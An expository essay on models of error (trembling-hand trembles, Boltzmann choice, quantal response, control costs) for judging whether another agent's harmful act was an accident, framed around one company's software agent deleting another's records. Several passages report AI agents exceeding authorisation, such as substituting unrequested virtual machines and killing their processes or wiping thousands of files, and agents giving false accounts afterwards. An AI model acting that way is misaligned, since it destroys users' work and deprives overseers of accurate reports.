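# Stakes-sensitive and stakes-insensitive models of error in judging other agents' harmful acts

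## What does an observer need to judge whether a harmful act was an accident?

An error model gives the probability that an agent does something other than what is best given its own values and knowledge. Psychologists use error models to explain how people read each other's behaviour, game theorists use them to describe players who sometimes make the wrong move, and AI researchers use them to infer the goals of a person or program from its behaviour. An observer who sees one agent harm another, but doesn't see the reasons, has to decide whether the harm was intended. That decision depends on how often the observer thinks such agents make errors, and on whether the observer expects fewer errors when more is at stake.

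Suppose a retailer and the carrier that trucks its goods keep their records in a shared data store. Each company has a software agent that reads and writes files there and runs commands with little supervision. One night, while clearing space, the retailer's agent deletes 40,000 of the carrier's delivery records. The carrier's agent notices the next morning that they are missing. Its log shows the command, the time and the account that ran it, but not the reason. The carrier's agent can restore what is recoverable and carry on as before, or it can lock the retailer's agent out, and the right choice depends on whether the deletion was an accident.

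Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Deletion made up 39% of the cases in which somebody suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Asking the agent afterwards would have revealed little about whether the harm was an accident. Where the reports record the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% apologised and 11% gave a false account of what had happened.

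### Slips and decision errors

A harm can come from an error in two ways. The first is an execution slip, in which the agent chose one act and a different one took place. In a case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent set out to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command interpreter reads a bare tilde as shorthand for that directory. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a similar fault in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the home directory's location, and deleted the home directory. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake", but an outsider with only the log would have to argue for that verdict.

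In a decision error, the agent carries out the act it chose, but it chose that act because of a false belief, poor planning or a misjudged value. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a clear case of false belief. A developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the original. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. The agent took them for ordinary folders and cleared them out. In under two minutes, it deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 files that were due for deletion anyway. Ten earlier tasks in the same job had gone without trouble.

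An accident is a harm that comes from an execution slip or a decision error and not from the agent's values. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart (one could describe the tilde case as a false belief about the command interpreter), but the carrier cares about whether the harm came from the agent's values, and in both cases it did not.

### Loss and harm

To say what an agent's values recommend, an observer needs a measure of each act's value, meaning how good the act is by those values. An act's loss is how much worse it is than the best act available, by the same values. An agent that takes its best act has a loss of zero, however much damage it does to others.

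Harm here means damage to others. On a standard philosophical definition, which Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg take up in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the carrier's disk was about to fail that night anyway, the deletion did little harm, whatever the retailer's agent was trying to do. Wu and colleagues showed people animations in which one figure moved boxes into or out of another's path. In two of the scenarios the figure blocked the other on purpose, and participants judged its responsibility differently depending on whether the other would otherwise have reached its goal. These experiments concern obstruction more than damage, but with damage too, how much harm an act did is a separate question from what the agent was trying to do.

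Harm enters the loss only as far as the acting agent cares about it. A simple way to write this is

value of an act = benefit to the agent + weight × harm to others

where the weight is negative for a caring agent, zero for an indifferent one and positive for a hostile one. Say that the retailer's agent can clear only its own old files, which is worth 10 to it and harms nobody, or can delete the carrier's records as well, which frees more space and is worth 12 but does 100 units of harm. The numbers are invented. The harm is 100 in every row of the table.

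| Retailer's agent | Weight on harm | Value of clearing its own files only | Value of deleting the carrier's too | Loss from the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | −1 | 10 | −88 | 98 |
| Barely caring | −0.05 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Hostile | +1 | 10 | 112 | 0 |

A fully caring agent's loss is nearly as large as the harm, but the other agents lose little or nothing. An observer who infers their loss from the size of the harm will badly misjudge it.

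*Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, uses the same device to explain how people recognise helping and hindering. In its model, an agent's own reward includes another agent's reward multiplied by a single number. Because this number weights the other's reward rather than the other's harm, the signs are reversed, with positive values for helpers and negative values for hinderers. Agents that want only some object, such as a flower in a maze, correspond to the indifferent case. Twenty adults watched short clips of two figures in a maze and judged whether the larger one wanted the flower, wanted a tree, or meant to help or hinder the smaller. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering, so people do seem to infer something like this weight from behaviour. But the larger figure's moves never failed, so the experiment did not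 cover execution slips, which are a large part of the carrier's problem.

A harmful act that is not an accident need not be malicious. The indifferent agent deletes the records because it wants the space, not because it made an error or wishes to hurt the carrier. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test for telling indifference from malice: an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer want to do the act were the outcome going to happen anyway. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to collect it, since he would leave the garage alone if the money came regardless. If the delivery records had already become useless to the carrier for some unrelated reason, an agent that wanted only to hurt the carrier would have no reason to delete them. The indifferent agent would still delete them for the space, so by this test it does not intend the harm. The paper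 classes such harms as accidental side-effects, which is a wider sense of "accident" than the one defined above, where an accident requires an error.

Real cases can be hard to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it substituted three other machines without asking. It killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. OpenAI attributes such misbehaviour mostly to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. It reserves its highest severity grade for acts that belong to "a broader misaligned plan", and reports none from this model. That judgment rests on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning.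 The carrier has no such access to the retailer's agent, and an observer with only a log of the substitution could not tell whether the model misjudged which machines the user meant, which is a decision error, or gave hardly any weight to what was on them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The carrier's agent has to work backwards from the act to the values behind it. Take a cut-down version of its problem, in which the retailer's agent is either caring or hostile. If it is caring, the deletion must have been an error and so an accident; if it is hostile, the deletion was what it wanted. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, state the rule for inferences of this type. The probability of a goal, given what the agent did, is proportional to the probability of doing that given the goal (the likelihood) times the probability of the goal beforehand (the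 prior). Writing this once for "caring" and once for "hostile" and dividing one by the other gives the odds form:

$$\frac{P(\text{caring} \mid \text{deletion})}{P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{deletion})} = \frac{P(\text{caring})}{P(\text{hostile})} \times \frac{P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{caring})}{P(\text{deletion} \mid \text{hostile})}$$

To find the odds that the deletion was an accident rather than intentional, an observer multiplies the odds before the deletion by the probability that an agent who meant no harm would do it, divided by the probability that an agent who meant harm would do it.

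Suppose the carrier's agent initially put the odds that its neighbour was caring rather than hostile at 99 to 1. It thinks a hostile agent would have a one in ten chance of deleting the records on a given night, since it has other nights and quieter ways to do damage. If a caring agent would delete them by mistake one night in 250, the odds are about 4 to 1 that the deletion was an accident. If the error rate is one night in 5,000, the odds are about 5 to 1 that it was intentional. Only the error rate differs between the two cases, since the log and the agent's prior opinion of its neighbour are the same.

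The number that changed is the probability that a caring agent deletes the records. A caring agent has no reason to delete them and would do so only by mistake, so the observer needs an error model to estimate this probability. The probability that a hostile agent deletes them depends much less on errors, because deletion is roughly what such an agent is trying to achieve. Without an error model, the observer has no numerator for the last fraction and cannot judge whether the deletion was an accident.

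Zhong and colleagues sort their 290 reports of past incidents by cause. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them. It pursued the wrong goal in 76, went beyond the scope of the task in 50 and used a tool incorrectly in 27, with some overlap. The reports show what errors look like, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody filed a report when an agent deleted the right files. They also mostly concern agents working for the person who lost the data, where hostility is hardly in question.

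Once indifferent agents are included again, the carrier has more than one pair of odds to work out. An indifferent agent can also have accidents. If the carrier's records took up no space that the retailer's agent needed, the agent would gain nothing by deleting them, but it might still do so by mistyping a path. That harm would be an accident, but it would give the carrier no reason to think that the agent cares about the carrier's files. The carrier probably wants to know both whether the act was an accident and whether the agent is safe to share a data store with, and these are separate questions.

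### Running a model of choice in reverse

This way of reasoning is called inverse planning when the likelihoods come from a model of how the agent chooses. The observer reverses the planning process, working back from an act to the goals or values that would have made it sensible. According to *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), an observer can estimate the likelihood by imagining the agent's planning and treating better acts as more likely.

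The observer's error model affects how likely it finds each explanation of an act, and therefore what it concludes. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed destination has to conclude that she pursues it erratically, while an observer who allows that goals can change may conclude that she changed her mind. Error and motive are alternative explanations for the same behaviour. Likewise, the carrier's agent will attribute every deletion to error if it never considers that its neighbour might be indifferent or hostile, and to values if it thinks its neighbour never errs.

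*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows that the goal inferred from the same acts can depend on the error model. Participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five known words. In one sequence, the agent stacked "paer". As soon as the four letters were up, people inferred that the goal was "pear", and so did a model that allows an agent to confuse its goal with a similar one. A model that allows only noise in the individual moves favoured a word like "reap", which takes fewer further moves to reach from "paer". This does not show that costly errors are rarer, because the two models differ both in which errors they allow and in how they set the odds of an error.

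### Two kinds of error model

Models of error differ on whether the stakes of an error affect its probability. In a stakes-insensitive model, the agent errs at a fixed rate, much as a typist hits the wrong key about as often in a shopping list as in a contract. A caring agent is as likely to delete the carrier's whole archive by mistake as to delete one empty folder. Epsilon-greedy choice, where the agent takes its best act except for a small fixed chance of a random one, is an example, as are the uniform trembles of game theory. In a stakes-sensitive model, an error is less likely the more it sets back the agent's own goals. A caring agent might well delete an empty folder by mistake but would almost never delete the archive, so the worse the damage, the harder it is to believe that the agent cared. The usual example is Boltzmann choice, also known as softmax, which Baker and colleagues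 and Ullman and colleagues build into their models. Alanqary and colleagues use a fixed rate for slips in carrying out a move.

People use these models without doing any mathematics. An engineer at the carrier who says that nobody wipes 40,000 records by mistake is using a stakes-sensitive model, while a colleague who replies that one wrong character in a path is enough to do it is using a stakes-insensitive one. They can agree on what the log shows and on how much they trusted the retailer the day before, and still disagree about whether the deletion was an accident.

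The engineer who relies on stakes must also work out the loss separately for each kind of agent. The log and the missing files show the harm, but the model's input is the loss, which depends on how much the retailer's agent cares, and that is the point in dispute. With the numbers in the table, the deletion is a 98-point error if the agent is caring, a 3-point error if it barely cares, and no error if it is indifferent or hostile.

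## What do models with a constant error rate assume?

The engineer's colleague, who thinks that one wrong character could have wiped the archive, has less to work out. If errors come at a constant rate, the colleague needs to know which act was best for the retailer's agent, but not how much worse the other acts were. Epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest model of this type. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes its best act, and with probability ε it draws an act at random from all those open to it. If there are n acts and one of them is best, then

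$$P(\text{best act}) = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad P(\text{each inferior act}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

The best act gets a share of ε because the random draw sometimes lands on it.

Suppose ε is 0.04 and a caring agent chooses once a night what to delete. If it has two options, it picks the wrong one with probability 0.02, or one night in 50. If it has ten, it picks each of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.004, or one night in 250. One wrong option might be deleting a scratch file the agent would rather have kept, and another might be deleting the whole shared store. The model makes these two mistakes equally likely, and they would stay equally likely even if the store became a thousand times more valuable.

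Programmers consider this property a drawback. They use epsilon-greedy choice mainly to make a learning program try unfamiliar options, so the random acts are deliberate, not errors. O'Reilly's *The Softmax Algorithm*, a chapter of a programming handbook, compares a pair of slot machines that pay out 10% and 13% of the time with a pair that pay out 10% and 99% of the time. The program tries the worse machine with probability ε/2 in both cases, although that choice gives up far more reward in the second. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* also criticizes the rule for treating every act except the best one alike.

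The number of acts is a further difficulty for an observer. With 200 options instead of ten, the same ε of 0.04 gives each wrong act a probability of one in 5,000 instead of one in 250. At an error rate of one in 250, the carrier's odds were earlier 4 to 1 for an accident, and at one in 5,000 they were 5 to 1 for intent. So the observer's verdict can change just because they list more things the agent might have done, and it is not obvious how long the list should be. The carrier could count every path that its neighbour might type as a separate act, or it could count just two acts, deleting the right files and deleting the wrong ones. If m of the n acts would wipe the archive, the probability of wiping it by mistake is mε/n, so the observer needs to know what share of the possible mistakes would wipe it, which the formula doesn't supply.

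### Selten's trembling hand

Game theorists introduced small errors for a different purpose, to test predictions about players who hardly ever make them. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing its own plan alone. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the retailer's agent is indifferent to harm, and the carrier must decide in advance how to respond to a deletion. Each cell of this table lists the retailer's payoff first (the numbers are again invented).

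| | Carrier plans to restore from backup | Carrier plans to shut the store down |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent clears its own files only | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Retailer's agent deletes the carrier's too | 12, −20 | 0, −50 |

If the retailer's agent expects a shutdown, it leaves the carrier's records alone. The carrier then never has to act on its plan, so it gains nothing by changing it. So the bottom-left and top-right cells are both Nash equilibria, even though a shutdown would hurt the carrier more than the deletion did.

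If the retailer's agent deletes the records by mistake with some small probability ε, the carrier's expected loss is 20ε under the plan to restore and 50ε under the plan to shut down. Restoring is better for any ε above zero, however small, which rules out the equilibrium that rests on the threat. The argument does not require players to really err in this way.

Reinhard Selten had already found a way to exclude simple threats like this one, by requiring sensible play in every self-contained part of a game. His *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) replaced that requirement with a stricter one, because difficulties remained in other parts of a game that play never reaches. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the new definition. At each decision a player suffers "momentary insanity" with a small probability ε, and some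 unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the act. If σ(c) is the probability that this mechanism picks act c, then

$$P(c \text{ is played}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(c \text{ is intended}) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(c)$$

An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with trembles, as the trembles shrink to zero.

Selten's definition does not require every wrong move to have the same small probability, though people often summarise it that way. If every σ(c) equals 1/n and the player intends its best act, the formula reduces to epsilon-greedy choice. But Selten required only that every σ(c) be above zero, and ε can differ from one decision to another. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) likewise assigns a separate tremble value to each act at each decision. An equilibrium also counts as perfect if it survives just one such pattern of vanishing trembles,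 and in that pattern mistakes that lose the player more may be rarer than smaller mistakes, equally common or more common. The definition therefore leaves open whether stakes affect errors.

An example from van Damme, adapted here to the data store with one payoff filled in, shows that the pattern can matter. The retailer's agent does best by leaving the store alone, but it might make a mild mistake or a severe one, which is worse for it. The carrier must choose a nightly repair routine without seeing which mistake, if any, has happened. One routine is worth 1 to the carrier after either mistake. The other is worth nothing after the mild mistake and 1.5 after the severe one. If the mistakes are equally likely, the second routine is worth 0.75 on average after a mistake, so the first is better. The second is better only if the severe mistake is more than twice as likely as the mild one. Selten's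 definition allows those probabilities, so an equilibrium in which the carrier uses the second routine counts as perfect. Equal trembles exclude that equilibrium, as does Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, which makes mistakes much rarer when they are worse for the agent making them.

Later work introduced equal trembles. Van Damme reports that Harsanyi and Selten adopted them in 1988 for a concept they called uniform perfection. In *Approximate truth of perfectness*, an experiment on a three-player game from Selten's paper, the experimenters gave every choice of every player the same minimum probability, partly because unequal ones might have hinted to participants how they should play. These are reasons of convenience, and *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) acknowledges that uniform trembles have "no clear microfoundation", meaning that no account of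 individual behaviour would produce them. The assumption is also not always harmless. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that small random mutations sharpen the predictions of evolutionary models only if the modeller restricts how mutation rates vary between states.

Selten's device does little to help an observer estimate how often a real neighbour makes mistakes. *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*, the University of Bonn's page on his career, reports that he called himself a "methodic dualist", who worked on the theory of completely rational players and, separately, on the limits of real people's rationality.

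### A channel that flips the act

The same constant rate appears in information theory as the binary symmetric channel, a line that carries zeros and ones and flips each with a fixed probability. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, put such a channel between what a player intends and what the player does. Their setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or to defect, which benefits the defector at the other's expense. The only errors in this model are execution slips, in which a player who intends to cooperate defects, or the reverse, with probability ε.

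Let p be the observer's prior probability that the other player meant to cooperate in this round. After the observer sees a defection, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{meant to cooperate} \mid \text{defection}) = \frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This is more than one half exactly when p is greater than 1 − ε. The observer should therefore attribute a defection to error only if it thought beforehand that a deliberate defection was less likely than a slip. With a slip rate of 5%, p must be above 95%.

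The same rule explains why the carrier's two error rates led to opposite verdicts. On the carrier's numbers, the probability of a deliberate deletion was about one in 1,000, which is lower than the error rate of one in 250 but higher than the error rate of one in 5,000. The comparison does not depend on the value of the records.

Mahadew and Shock extend the rule to a run of h rounds. They compare a player who meant to cooperate throughout, so that every defection was a slip, with one who meant to defect throughout. The largest number of defections that the observer should attribute to noise is

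$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\big(p^h/(1-p^h)\big)}{\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)}\right)\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten rounds, a prior of 0.98 per round and a slip rate of 5%, the answer is five. That looks generous, but a player who meant to defect every time would have needed just as many slips to produce the five cooperative moves. The formula counts defections and gives each one the same weight. An observer who applied it to the data store would treat a deleted empty folder and a deleted archive as equally strong evidence of hostility.

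Inverse planning can include the same kind of slip. In the model by Alanqary and colleagues, the agent usually carries out the next step of its plan, but with a fixed probability ε it does some other available act instead, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. The random draw excludes the intended act, so each of the others has probability ε/(n − 1) rather than ε/n. With two acts, this is the flipping channel. The researchers attribute these slips to carelessness or poor motor control, and they handle bad plans and confused goals in separate parts of the model.

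Their evidence supports that separation more than it supports the constant rate. In one experiment, people watched a figure move through a maze towards one of three gems and judged which gem it wanted. When the figure took a few false steps and then corrected itself, models with noise only in the individual moves matched people's judgments slightly better than the full model did. When the figure had planned badly, those simpler models did much worse. But of the models that did well on false steps, one used a constant rate and another used Boltzmann choice, so the experiment does not show which of the two people assumed.

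### When a constant rate is reasonable

A constant error rate makes sense if the fault works the same way whatever is at stake, and if nobody tries harder to catch the errors that matter. For example, a network link that sometimes garbles file numbers will garble the number of an empty folder as often as the number of the archive. If the command runs as soon as it arrives, nobody can check it first.

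Even then, the wrong acts need not be equally likely. In the tilde case, the command interpreter would have sent the agent's deletion to the home directory every time, whatever the directory's value. The fault was therefore insensitive to stakes, but its target was not random. An observer who spread the error evenly over every directory on the disk would badly underestimate the chance of this accident. If the carrier knows how commands go wrong, it can make a better estimate than ε/n without considering stakes.

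A constant error rate leaves out checking, hesitation and care. Suppose the retailer's agent types a wrong path in one deletion out of 250, whatever the path leads to. Before it deletes anything large, it lists the files and compares them with its instructions, which catches 95% of the wrong paths. It would still delete scratch files by mistake once in 250 deletions, but the archive only once in 5,000. The agent's overall error rate therefore depends on the stakes, even though its rate of typing errors does not. But a check helps only against faults it can detect. If the agent had stopped to confirm that it wanted to delete "~", it would have answered yes, because the name was right and the fault came later.

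Selten also assumed that mistakes at different decisions are independent, so one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Software faults often break this assumption. In the Claude Code case, one false belief led to tens of thousands of wrong deletions. An observer who treated each deletion as a separate error would conclude that no well-meaning agent could have made them all, but the agent had made one error and acted on it consistently. If the carrier assumes a constant error rate, it should count faults rather than files, although its log lists only the files.

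These models don't require every agent to have the same error rate. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes people who choose their best option except when they tremble, in which case every option is equally likely, and compares people who differ only in how often they tremble. One company's agent can make errors more often than another's, and an agent's error rate can fall with practice, as a learning program's does when its programmer lowers ε over time. The model remains insensitive to stakes as long as each agent's error rate at a given time is the same whether the stakes are low or high.

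That lets the carrier estimate the rate from common mistakes, such as misfiled notes and mistyped folder names. Wiped archives are too rare to count, but if the rate really is constant, the common mistakes show how often the retailer's agent would wipe an archive by mistake. If the agent is more careful with archives than with notes, the estimate will be too high, and the carrier will be too ready to call the deletion an accident.

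## What do models in which costly errors are rarer assume?

An observer who thinks that the retailer's agent takes more care with archives than with notes needs a model that relates the probability of an error to its cost. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, added such a relation to Selten's trembles. His condition compares any two acts open to a player. If act a is worse for that player than act b, given what the others do, then

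$$P(a) \le \varepsilon\,P(b)$$

for some small ε. A proper equilibrium is the limit of patterns of play that meet this condition as ε shrinks to zero. If ε is 0.01, a player makes a mild mistake at most a hundredth as often as it takes its best act, and a severe mistake at most a hundredth as often as the mild one, or one time in 10,000.

The condition uses only the ranking of the acts by payoff, so an observer can learn from it which mistake is rarer but not how rare it is. Suppose the retailer's agent would lose 2 units of payoff by mistakenly deleting a scratch file and 98 by mistakenly deleting the archive. Deleting the archive is then at most ε times as likely as deleting the scratch file, and the same limit would apply if the agent lost only 2.1 units by deleting the archive.

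Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx (2012), in *A Strategic Foundation for Proper Equilibrium*, object that Myerson gives no reason why mistakes should follow this ranking. To provide one, they assume that every act has the same small probability ε of being unavailable, so each player prepares a list of back-ups. A player carries out its first choice with probability 1 − ε, its second with probability (1 − ε)ε, its third with probability (1 − ε)ε², and so on. A player that wants the best result lists its acts from best to worst, so each step down the list is rarer by a factor of ε. In two-player games this produces exactly Myerson's equilibria, and in larger games it produces some of them. But it is an odd account of accidents such as mistyping a path, because it implies that the retailer's agent would delete the archive only when everything it preferred to do was unavailable.

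### Boltzmann choice

Boltzmann choice also says how much rarer the costlier error is. If V(a) is the value of act a to the agent and β is the precision, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

At a precision of zero the agent picks at random, and at a very high precision it nearly always takes its best act. If there are only two acts and the worse one has a loss of L, the formula reduces to

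$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta L}}$$

At precision 1, the probability of an error is about 0.12 for a loss of 2, 0.0067 for a loss of 5, 0.000045 for a loss of 10 and 0.000000002 for a loss of 20. Each extra unit of loss divides the odds of an error by about 2.7, and doubling the loss squares them. Two acts meet Myerson's condition for ε = 0.01 if their losses differ by at least 4.6.

The fully caring agent in the earlier example had a loss of 98 from deleting the carrier's records. At precision 1, it would delete them by mistake less than once in 10⁴² choices. At precision 0.1, it would do so about once in 18,000 choices, and at precision 0.05, about once in 135. Whether a severe accident is credible under the formula therefore depends on the precision, which the observer has to determine separately.

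Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea that costly errors are rarer to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger, and answered less consistently when the difference was small. The simplest such rule, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, sets the probability of choosing an act to its value divided by the sum of all the values. The rule doesn't work if a value is negative, and adding the same constant to every value changes the probabilities. With values of 10 and 12 the agent errs 45% of the time, but with values of 1,010 and 1,012 it errs almost 50% of the time. Replacing each value with its exponential removes both problems, and only differences in value then affect the probabilities.

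### Players who expect each other to err

In a game, how much a player loses by making a mistake can depend on how often the other players make mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, account for this by defining an equilibrium in which each player makes errors but more often chooses acts that are worth more to it, and correctly expects the others to do the same.

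Take the earlier game between the two companies, in which the retailer's agent gets 10 for leaving the carrier's records alone and 12 or nothing for deleting them, depending on whether the carrier restores them or shuts the store down. A shutdown costs the carrier 30 more than restoring. If d is the probability of deletion and q the probability that the carrier plans to restore, a quantal response equilibrium with Boltzmann choice must satisfy

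$$d = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(10-12q)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-30\beta d}}$$

At precision 1, the only solution has d at about 0.88 and q at almost exactly 1. The threat of a shutdown is not credible, because carrying it out would greatly reduce the carrier's own payoff. At precision 0.1, d is about 0.49 and q is about 0.82. The carrier plans a shutdown by mistake almost one time in five, which lowers the value of deletion to 9.8, slightly below the 10 for leaving the carrier's files alone. The retailer's agent is therefore nearly indifferent between its two acts and takes each about half the time. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that these equilibria approach Nash equilibria as errors disappear, and that in almost all games they single out one.

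In the general version of the theory, an agent sees each act's value with some random noise and takes the act that looks best. Boltzmann choice results if the noise for each act is drawn independently from a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without enough restrictions on the noise, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this requires noise that affects acts differently. For example, noise that usually makes one bad act look better than it is, and occasionally makes it look far worse, can average zero and still lead the agent to choose that act most of the time. If the noise is independent across acts and has the same distribution for each, the agent is always at least as likely to choose a better act as a worse one.

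That answers the critics for the purpose of testing the theory, but an observer of software can't assume equal noise. The tilde fault, for example, always made the same costly act more likely.

### Paying to avoid errors

With noisy values, costly errors are rare because it takes a lot of noise to hide a large difference. They may also be rare because the agent takes more care when it has more to lose. van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, model this as a purchase. The agent chooses its own mistake probability ε and pays δv(ε) to keep it there, where δ is the price of care and v rises without limit as ε approaches zero. If a mistake has an expected loss of L, the agent does best by minimising εL + δv(ε), which requires

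$$-\delta\,v'(\varepsilon) = L$$

In other words, the agent reduces its mistake probability until a further small reduction would cost as much as it saves. Each reduction costs more than the one before, so a larger loss justifies a lower mistake probability. This holds for any v of the shape they assume. If v(ε) = ε − ln ε, a logarithmic cost, then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1+L/\delta}$$

Once the loss is large compared with δ, a mistake that causes ten times the loss is about a tenth as likely. This ratio stays near one tenth however small control costs become, but Myerson's condition requires it to shrink to zero. Kleppe and colleagues point out, citing van Damme's earlier work, that control costs therefore cannot justify proper equilibrium.

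A different cost leads to Boltzmann choice. Suppose an agent with two acts picks the worse one with probability e and maximises

$$-eL - \frac{1}{\beta}\big[e\ln e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)\big]$$

The bracket is the negative of the entropy of the agent's behaviour, where entropy measures how unpredictable that behaviour is. The penalty is lowest for tossing a coin and rises as the agent becomes more reliable. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(e/(1 − e)) = −βL, and solving for e gives the Boltzmann formula above. A high precision now means that the penalty for care is small. The penalty for perfect reliability is finite, ln 2/β more than for tossing a coin, but the penalty per unit of error removed grows without limit as e approaches zero, so the agent always retains some chance of error.

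*Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints* (2026) states the same trade-off for a range of acts, with a cost that grows as behaviour departs from uniformly random choice. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, credit van Damme, and Mattsson and Weibull, with the interpretation that an agent weighs errors against the cost of avoiding them. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, likewise measure the cost of reducing mistakes by the reduction in entropy.

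The two costs lead to different patterns of error when several things can go wrong. In van Damme and Weibull's model, the agent controls how often it slips, but the relative odds of different slips are fixed in advance. If the retailer's agent could delete either a scratch file or the archive by mistake, it would slip less often overall because the archive is valuable, but the same share of its slips would delete the archive. With an entropy cost, the agent protects the archive more than the scratch file.

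In both models the agent responds to the loss it expects, which may be much smaller than the worst possible loss. Van Damme and Weibull describe a game in which one player's mistake lowers its own payoff only if the other player also makes a mistake. As care gets easier, the other player makes fewer mistakes, so the first player has less reason to avoid its own, and its error rate never falls to zero. Similarly, a caring agent that believed the carrier had good backups might take little care with the carrier's archive. If the backups were missing, the observer would see a great deal of harm from an error that the agent had expected to do little.

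### How quickly errors become rare

As the loss grows, the probability of error falls even faster with normally distributed noise than with Boltzmann choice. Economists call the first model probit and the second logit. The next table compares the models for two acts. Each model is set to give an error probability of 0.12 at a loss of 2, so they differ only in how that probability changes as the loss grows.

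| Loss | Constant rate | Logarithmic control cost | Boltzmann choice | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.051 | 0.0067 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.026 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.000000002 | 2 × 10⁻³² |

The models in the last three columns are all stakes-sensitive, but at a loss of 20 the logarithmic cost model is much closer to the constant rate than to Boltzmann choice. How stakes-sensitive a model is depends on how fast the error probability falls as the loss grows. The engineer who says that nobody wipes 40,000 records by mistake must assume both that people are careful with valuable things and that the error probability falls steeply. The agent in the earlier example, which checks large deletions and catches 95% of its wrong paths, makes one-twentieth as many errors when the stakes are high, but raising the stakes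 further doesn't reduce its errors unless it also checks harder.

With a quadratic cost instead, which Fudenberg and colleagues also mention, the error probability falls linearly as the loss grows and reaches zero at a finite loss, so errors that lose at least that much never happen. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that a suitable generalised entropy cost can reproduce any model in which an agent adds noise to each act's value and chooses the act with the highest total. The idea that agents incur a cost to avoid errors therefore explains why costly errors are rarer, but it is compatible with many rates of decline.

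If the probability of an error falls steeply as its cost rises, an agent can do worse on average when all its options improve. Ke (2018) illustrates this with two menus in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*. The first offers an option worth 2 and a disastrously bad one, and the second offers options worth 2.1 and 1. At precision 1, an agent with Boltzmann choice gets nearly 2 on average from the first menu and only about 1.8 from the second, because it almost never picks the disaster but quite often picks the option worth 1.

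The expected loss from errors, which is the loss times the probability of an error, also falls as the loss grows. At precision 1, the Boltzmann formula gives 0.24 for a loss of 2, 0.03 for a loss of 5 and 0.0005 for a loss of 10. If the retailer's agent behaved like this, giving it access to something irreplaceable would add almost nothing to the retailer's expected losses. Companies that keep agents away from their most valuable files presumably don't assume this. With the logarithmic cost in the table, the expected loss rises slowly from 0.24 towards a limit of 0.27, and with a constant error rate it grows in proportion to the loss.

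### Precision and the scale of values

In the Boltzmann formula, precision appears multiplied by value. An agent with a precision of 0.05 and a loss of 98 errs as often as an agent with a precision of 1 and a loss of 4.9, about once in 135 choices. Doubling every value and halving the precision would leave an agent's behaviour unchanged. An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether an agent is careless about things that matter greatly to it or careful about things that matter little.

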